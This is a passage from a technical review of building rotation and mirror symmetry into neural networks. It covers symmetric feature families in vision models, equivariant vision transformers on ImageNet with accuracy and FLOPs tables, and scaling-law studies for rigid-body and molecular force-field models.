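The method doesn't need a group, so it can also find families that have none. In the vision transformer DINOv3, one block runs smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. The dog heads with short and long snouts in InceptionV1 may be a family of this kind, which a group crosscoder could not describe. But the method doesn't identify which blocks are symmetries, so someone has to work out what varies within each block, as Fel and colleagues did with drawings of curves.

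### Families that repeat after a half-turn

According to Fel and colleagues, the 2020 article on equivariance by Olah and colleagues found families of curve neurons that repeat after 180° instead of 360°. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that these neurons read the second harmonic.

The 2020 observation seems to concern other features, such as detectors for lines and for edges where it doesn't matter which side is brighter. Unlike curves, these shapes look the same after a half-turn. Gorton's comparison of blocks supports this distinction.

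The curve neurons of conv2d2 and mixed3a come closer to what Fel and colleagues describe, because they also respond weakly to their preferred curve rotated by 180°. But a neuron's response repeats after 180° only if it is equally strong for both curves. A second harmonic in the layer's activity doesn't imply that any neuron's response repeats this way. The bell-shaped tuning curves in the calculation above have a single peak, and 30% of their variance is still in the second harmonic.

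### From features to weights

Finding the families is only part of reading a circuit. The large reductions in work come from symmetry in the weights, but the group crosscoder, the equivariant autoencoder and the curve block all describe activations. None of the three papers checks whether the kernels between two families are rotated copies of one another. Erdogan and Lucic leave the interaction of features across layers to future work.

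Circuits read from the new features may also not match what the network does, a risk Lindsey and colleagues raise for their original method. In a hypothetical example, a crosscoder finds three features where separate autoencoders for each layer find 13, which makes the circuit much simpler. But they warn that the simpler account of causes probably differs from what the model does. Group crosscoders carry a similar risk because InceptionV1, when it processes one upright photograph, computes only the activations described by the first block. The other 31 blocks refer to images it hasn't processed.

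Analysis tools weaken one argument for building symmetries in, which is that finding families by hand is slow. The tools work on already trained networks without changing them, whereas Olah and colleagues' network with sixteen rotated copies had very poor accuracy. An equivariant architecture still has the advantage that its copies are exact.

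## Whether built-in symmetry pays in accuracy and computation

Exact copies make a network easier to interpret, but few people will want to interpret a network that is inaccurate or too slow to use. Early networks with group convolutions needed several times as much computation as ordinary networks with the same number of weights. More recent studies have compared larger networks with and without built-in symmetry and measured the computation each used.

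### Mirror symmetry on ImageNet

Bökman and colleagues built mirror-equivariant versions of three image classifiers: ConvNeXt, the vision transformer (ViT) and ResMLP, which is the same type of network as MLP-Mixer. Their method depends on keeping two kinds of channel separate throughout the network. When the image is mirrored, the maps in both kinds of channel are mirrored, and those in the second kind also change sign.

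The first layer creates the two kinds of features by applying symmetric and antisymmetric filters in equal numbers. On the row of pixels (0, 1, 3), the symmetric filter (1, 2, 1) gives 5 and the antisymmetric filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 3. On the mirrored row (3, 1, 0), the symmetric filter still gives 5, and the antisymmetric filter gives −3.

As in the earlier example with sums and differences, a linear layer then can't have weights connecting one kind to the other, which halves the number of weights and multiplications.

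The other parts of the network need only small changes. Attention scores are products of features, so two changes of sign cancel out. In ConvNeXt, an antisymmetric depthwise filter turns one kind of channel into the other, and a symmetric filter leaves the kind unchanged. The final classifier reads only channels that don't change sign, so its output is invariant.

The table compares ordinary and mirror-equivariant networks on ImageNet accuracy, billions of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image, and images processed per second on one graphics processor. Each cell gives the ordinary network's value first.

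| Network | Accuracy | Billion FLOPs | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% / 76.8% | 4.3 / 2.3 | 9,649 / 7,851 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.0% / 81.3% | 17.0 / 8.6 | 3,890 / 4,094 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% / 82.6% | 60.0 / 30.3 | 1,284 / 1,527 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 79.4% / 74.9% | 6.0 / 3.1 | 6,445 / 7,025 |
| ResMLP-B24 | 81.0% / 80.8% | 23.2 / 11.7 | 2,482 / 3,459 |
| ViT-B | 83.1% / 82.2% | 17.7 / 9.3 | 3,088 / 3,266 |
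| ViT-L | 84.2% / 83.4% | 61.9 / 32.2 | 1,064 / 1,204 |
| ViT-H | 84.6% / 84.4% | 168.0 / 87.3 | 431 / 501 |

The small equivariant networks lose several points of accuracy, and the largest lose almost nothing. Bökman and colleagues reused the ordinary networks' training recipes unchanged, and they suspect that these regularize the small equivariant networks too heavily, since those have half the weights. They trained each network only once, and the equivariant version of the smallest transformer, ViT-S, never converged. An even larger equivariant ResMLP beat its ordinary counterpart by 81.5% to 80.4%, but that ordinary network did worse than the smaller ResMLP-B24, so its training had probably gone wrong.

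Using a smaller ordinary network can also halve the computation. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the FLOPs between ViT-B and ViT-L, an ordinary transformer with 32.2 billion FLOPs would reach about 83.6%, slightly more than the 83.4% of the equivariant ViT-L. The same estimate for ConvNeXt gives 82.3%, slightly less than the equivariant network's 82.6%. With one training run per network, neither difference means much. Full mirror symmetry therefore seems to save about as much computation as shrinking the network would, for similar accuracy.

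Transformers with mirror symmetry in only the first half of their layers did better. The hybrid ViT-L reached 84.5% accuracy with 47.0 billion FLOPs, compared with an estimated 84.0% for an ordinary network. The hybrid ViT-H reached 85.0%, the best result in the study, with 127.6 billion FLOPs.

### The eight symmetries of a square

*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the eight combinations of quarter-turns and mirroring. Taking sums and differences converts a feature's eight responses, one per orientation, into four single numbers and two pairs. Each single number either stays the same or changes sign under a quarter-turn, and likewise under mirroring, and each of the four has a different combination of these behaviours. Each pair changes like the coordinates of an arrow that is turned or mirrored.

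In a layer that maps eight such numbers to another eight, each single number can connect only to the one that behaves the same way, which takes four weights and four multiplications. Each of the two input pairs can connect to both output pairs, which takes 2 × 2 = 4 weights. Each of these weights multiplies both coordinates of a pair, so the four weights take eight multiplications. In total, the layer uses 8 weights and 12 multiplications, compared with 64 of each in an ordinary layer. That is 8 times fewer weights and about 5.3 times fewer multiplications.

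Nordström and colleagues imposed the symmetry on the first half of the transformer's blocks (a block is an attention layer followed by two linear layers). In the hybrid version, the remaining blocks are ordinary ones that receive the features unchanged. In the invariant version, the network first removes all information about orientation. They trained both on ImageNet with the settings of the ordinary transformer:

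| ViT-H | Weights (millions) | Billion FLOPs | Images per second | Accuracy | Change on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 632 | 167.8 | 569 | 84.6% | −12.6 |
| mirror symmetry, hybrid | 474 | 127.4 | 640 | 85.0% | −13.4 |
| eight symmetries, hybrid | 356 | 102.3 | 660 | 85.0% | −13.4 |
| eight symmetries, invariant | 362 | 104.0 | 657 | 84.7% | 0.0 |

The hybrid with eight symmetries uses 61% of the ordinary network's FLOPs and is slightly more accurate. Its accuracy falls as much as the ordinary network's when the test images are rotated, because its later blocks can use orientation. Only the invariant version keeps its accuracy on rotated images, but it is 0.3 points less accurate than the hybrid on upright ones. For the smaller ViT-L, the ordinary network is 84.2% accurate, the hybrid 84.5% and the invariant version 84.0%.

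Nordström and colleagues chose to make half the blocks equivariant because, when they varied the number in the 24-block ViT-L, twelve gave a good balance between computation and accuracy. The invariant version did worse with few equivariant blocks because it then discarded orientation very early. These results match the partial view's prediction that, for upright photographs, symmetry helps in the early layers and hinders in the late ones.

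Having fewer weights could also have helped, regardless of symmetry. To test this, Nordström and colleagues trained a ViT-B with the same sparse layers but replaced its equivariant first layer with an unconstrained one, so the separate groups of channels no longer had to correspond to different behaviours under rotation and mirroring. Accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for the equivariant hybrid. This is the most direct evidence in either image study that symmetry helps beyond reducing the number of weights, although the difference is small and comes from one comparison.

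The results also carried over to DINOv2, a method for training without labels. A simple classifier on the features of the hybrid ViT-H reached 82.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary network. On ADE20K, which tests labelling every region of a scene, the hybrid scored 35.1 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 34.7 for the ordinary network and 33.9 for the invariant version. The invariant version's lower score is not surprising, because labelling regions depends on knowing which way is up at least as much as naming one object does.

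### Why fewer operations save less time

The hybrid ViT-H with eight symmetries performs 39% fewer operations than the ordinary network but processes only 16% more images per second. Going from mirror symmetry to all eight symmetries cuts operations by a fifth but makes the network only 3% faster.

Nordström and colleagues explain this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a layer performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Take a linear layer from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, applied to 64 images of 196 patches each, with two bytes per number:

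| | Ordinary layer | Layer with eight symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| operations | 105 billion | 20 billion |
| data moved | 137 million bytes | 129 million bytes |
| operations per byte | about 770 | about 150 |
| measured time | 0.47 ms | 0.19 ms |

The symmetric layer has far fewer weights to load but just as many activations, which make up most of the data. The graphics processor in the test, an A100, can perform 156 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The ordinary layer needs well over 156 operations per byte, so arithmetic determines its speed. The symmetric layer needs slightly fewer than 156, so the processor spends part of its time waiting for data, and the layer runs about 2.6 times faster than the ordinary one instead of 5.3 times.

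Wider layers reduce the problem, because the number of operations grows faster than the amount of data. With 8,192 input channels and 32,768 output channels, the symmetric layer ran 4.6 times faster. Nordström and colleagues also timed whole transformers in which every block was equivariant. ViT-L ran 1.32 times faster, and ViT-22B, one of the largest vision transformers, ran 3.54 times faster. They didn't train the largest networks, so it is unknown whether these would keep their accuracy.

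Speed also depends on software. In the study by Bökman and colleagues, the mirror-equivariant ConvNeXt-S was slower than the ordinary one despite needing about half the operations. Standard convolution routines also miss some possible savings, such as computing a·x + a·y as a·(x + y) when two filter weights are equal, which saves a multiplication. Bökman and colleagues left the specialised code to future work and recommended reporting weights, FLOPs and measured speed together.

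### Aerial photographs and very small transformers

Ông and Bökman (June 2026) generalised these designs to any finite group of rotations and reflections in the plane in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*. For 60° rotations, they divide the image into hexagonal patches, since a square grid doesn't map onto itself under such a rotation.

Ông and Bökman also prove two results about what the constraint excludes. An equivariant attention layer with a single head can compute every equivariant function that an ordinary single-head layer can. A transformer built for a subgroup can compute every function that a matching transformer built for the larger group can. One could therefore begin training with a large symmetry group and later switch to a smaller one without losing what the network has learned, though they have not tried this.

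The experiments used PatternNet, a collection of 30,400 aerial photographs in 38 classes. Aerial photographs have no natural upright orientation, so the symmetry suits them much better than it suits ImageNet. The equivariant transformers clearly outperformed ordinary ones with the same number of weights when there were 64 training images per class, but the differences almost disappeared with all 640.

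A larger group was not always better either. With little data, the hexagonal transformer with three rotations and three reflections did slightly better than the one with all twelve symmetries of the hexagon. Ông and Bökman conjecture that an invariant classifier relies mainly on invariant features. In their design, only 1/n of the features are invariant for a group of n transformations, so a large group may leave too few. This fits the earlier finding that trained molecular networks left many of their direction-dependent features unused.

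These results are preliminary. None of the networks had more than half a million weights, about a thousandth of the size of ViT-H. At that size, the savings in computation don't appear.

### Rigid bodies and a constant advantage

Comparing a single pair of networks can't show whether an advantage will last as computation grows, which is what Sutton's argument is about. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024) by training many networks of different sizes. They were motivated partly by the success of AlphaFold 3 and the conformer model, neither of which has built-in rotation symmetry.

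The task was to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide in a simulation. Each object is a mesh of small triangles, and a scene has about 5,500 triangles on average. The network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way, so the symmetry is exact. Simulation also provides as much data as the experiment needs.

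Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, a similar model that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Both models treat the triangles as an unordered set and move each object as a rigid whole, so even the ordinary transformer has some knowledge built in.

They trained networks with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs and fitted the error on new scenes to the formula

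L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of triangles processed in training. From this they derived the lowest error that each kind of transformer can reach with C FLOPs, if one divides the computation between N and D in the best way:

L(ordinary) = 1.03 / C^0.268
L(equivariant) = 0.14 / C^0.236

For C = 10¹⁸, the first formula gives 1.03 / 10^4.824 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second gives 0.14 / 10^4.248 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, about half as much. To match the second value, the ordinary transformer would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly twelve times the computation.

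The ordinary transformer has the slightly larger exponent, so its error falls a little faster. According to the formulas, the equivariant transformer's error is 44% of the ordinary one's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 55% at 10¹⁹. The two would be equal when

C^(0.268 − 0.236) = 1.03 / 0.14 ≈ 7.4,

which gives C ≈ 10²⁷. That is a hundred million times the largest budget tested. The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents are 0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267, so they overlap almost completely. The data are consistent with a crossing, with a constant advantage and with an advantage that grows.

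The best way to use extra computation also differs between the two kinds of transformer. With a hundred times more computation, the ordinary transformer should have about 4 times as many weights and train on 26 times as many triangles, while the equivariant one should have about 23 times as many weights and train on only 4 times as many triangles. Comparing them at the best proportions for one would therefore put the other at a disadvantage.

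In another set of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues kept the computation at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct data. The equivariant transformer's advantage over an ordinary one trained without augmentation was much larger when data were scarce. Augmentation, which randomly rotated, shifted and reflected the scenes, closed this gap when training passed through a small dataset thousands of times. When data were so plentiful that the network saw each scene only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer was still better for the same amount of computation.

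### Force fields and a growing advantage

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion. They trained networks of four designs on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. All four designs pass messages between neighbouring atoms. One is unconstrained, and the other three respect rotation exactly but describe geometry in different ways.

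They fitted the lowest error to F / C^γ, with C in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The last three columns of the table follow from their values of F and γ:

| Network | Description of geometry | γ | Computation needed to halve the error | Error at C = 1 | Error at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconstrained | raw directions between atoms | 0.142 | × 132 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | × 55 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
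| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | × 15 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | higher-order features | 0.403 | × 5.6 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

A smaller F reduces the error by the same proportion at every budget. A larger γ gives an advantage that grows with the budget and eventually outweighs any difference in F. For example, GemNet-OC starts with a much lower error than eSEN, but eSEN's error becomes the lower of the two at about C = 12. As C increases from 1 to 100, the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to eSEN's rises from 1.3 to more than 4. If this trend continued, building in symmetry would become more worthwhile with scale, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

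Ngo and Ravanbakhsh attribute the larger exponents to a higher degree of equivariance. But EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all exactly equivariant to rotation, so their degree of equivariance can't explain the large differences among their exponents. Raising the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions are equally equivariant and differ only in how finely they describe directions. PET, the unconstrained model for atoms, also needed finer descriptions of direction before it could learn its hardest target.

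Comparing the unconstrained network with EGNN comes closest to isolating the effect of symmetry, since both use messages between pairs of atoms. The exponent rises only from 0.142 for the unconstrained network to 0.173 for EGNN. But the two also differ in other ways. For example, EGNN had 12 layers, while the unconstrained network had 5 because adding more made it worse.

The unconstrained network may also be a weak example of its kind. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to include an ordinary transformer but found its training unstable at larger sizes. The successful unconstrained models for molecules, such as AlphaFold 3 and PET, are transformers, so the study doesn't show how those would scale. The largest eSEN in the study had only 3.7 million weights, while the largest unconstrained network had 79 million.

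Other experiments in the study show that the unconstrained network can't easily make up the difference. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained it for 100 passes through 1% of the data, it overfitted. Augmentation restored the original trend, with an exponent of about 0.14, but didn't improve on it. Penalizing inconsistent predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule left the exponent unchanged and made training take six times as much computation.

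They also averaged the finished network's predictions over several orientations. This reduced the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged, and adding more orientations soon stopped helping. According to Elesedy and Zaidi's result, such averaging removes the part of a squared error that comes from imperfect symmetry. The growing gap therefore comes mostly from how accurately the networks predict forces and energies, and much less from how consistent their predictions are across orientations. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) derives a measure of this kind for convex losses, expressing the equivariance error as a percentage of the total loss. Reporting this percentage for every network in a scaling study would show how much of a gap exact symmetry could close after training.

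### Nominal FLOPs and hours of training

Both physics studies count nominal FLOPs, an estimate based on the number of weights, the amount of data and the design of the network. Brehmer and colleagues use

C ≈ ξ·N·D,

with ξ = 6 for the ordinary transformer and about 61 for the equivariant one. The equivariant transformer thus performs ten times as many operations per weight, and the comparison at equal C already takes this into account.

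A FLOP count doesn't measure how fast the hardware performs the operations. The equivariant transformer divides its work into many small steps that leave the graphics processor partly idle. Brehmer and colleagues report that networks with the same nominal FLOPs differed up to tenfold in training time, which could cancel most of the twelvefold advantage calculated above. They expect better code to narrow the gap, but they don't settle which transformer is more efficient in practice.

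Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained all their networks on identical hardware and also fitted error as a function of training hours. The designs with more elaborate geometric features again had the larger exponents. So for force fields, the result doesn't depend on measuring computation in idealised operations, although the objections to attributing it to symmetry remain.

### From molecules to photographs

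These findings only partly apply to image networks. Orientation is a useful clue in a photograph but not in a molecule, and the best image networks described above impose symmetry in only half of their layers.

The image networks also have much less symmetry to learn. Rotations in three dimensions form a continuous group, and a network may need many examples to cover them. Mirroring adds only one new version of each photograph, which standard training already supplies through random flips. Building in mirror symmetry therefore replaces something that augmentation provides with little extra computation.

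The computational trade-off also differs. The equivariant transformer for rigid bodies needs ten times as many operations per weight as an ordinary transformer. In the image transformers, linear layers with mirror symmetry need the same number of operations per weight as ordinary ones, and those with all eight symmetries of the square need one and a half times as many. Slowness is a serious objection to equivariant layers in molecular modelling, but a weaker one for these image networks.

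Neither ImageNet study tests whether symmetry improves the exponent. The accuracy gap between ordinary and mirror-equivariant ConvNeXts shrinks from 2.9 points to zero as the networks grow. This could mean that equivariant networks scale better, but it could equally mean that large networks have more weights than they need. The ordinary ConvNeXt-L has three and a half times as many weights as ConvNeXt-B and is only 0.6 points more accurate, so halving the weights at that size should reduce accuracy only slightly, even without symmetry. Telling these explanations apart would require training image networks of many sizes on much more data than ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.
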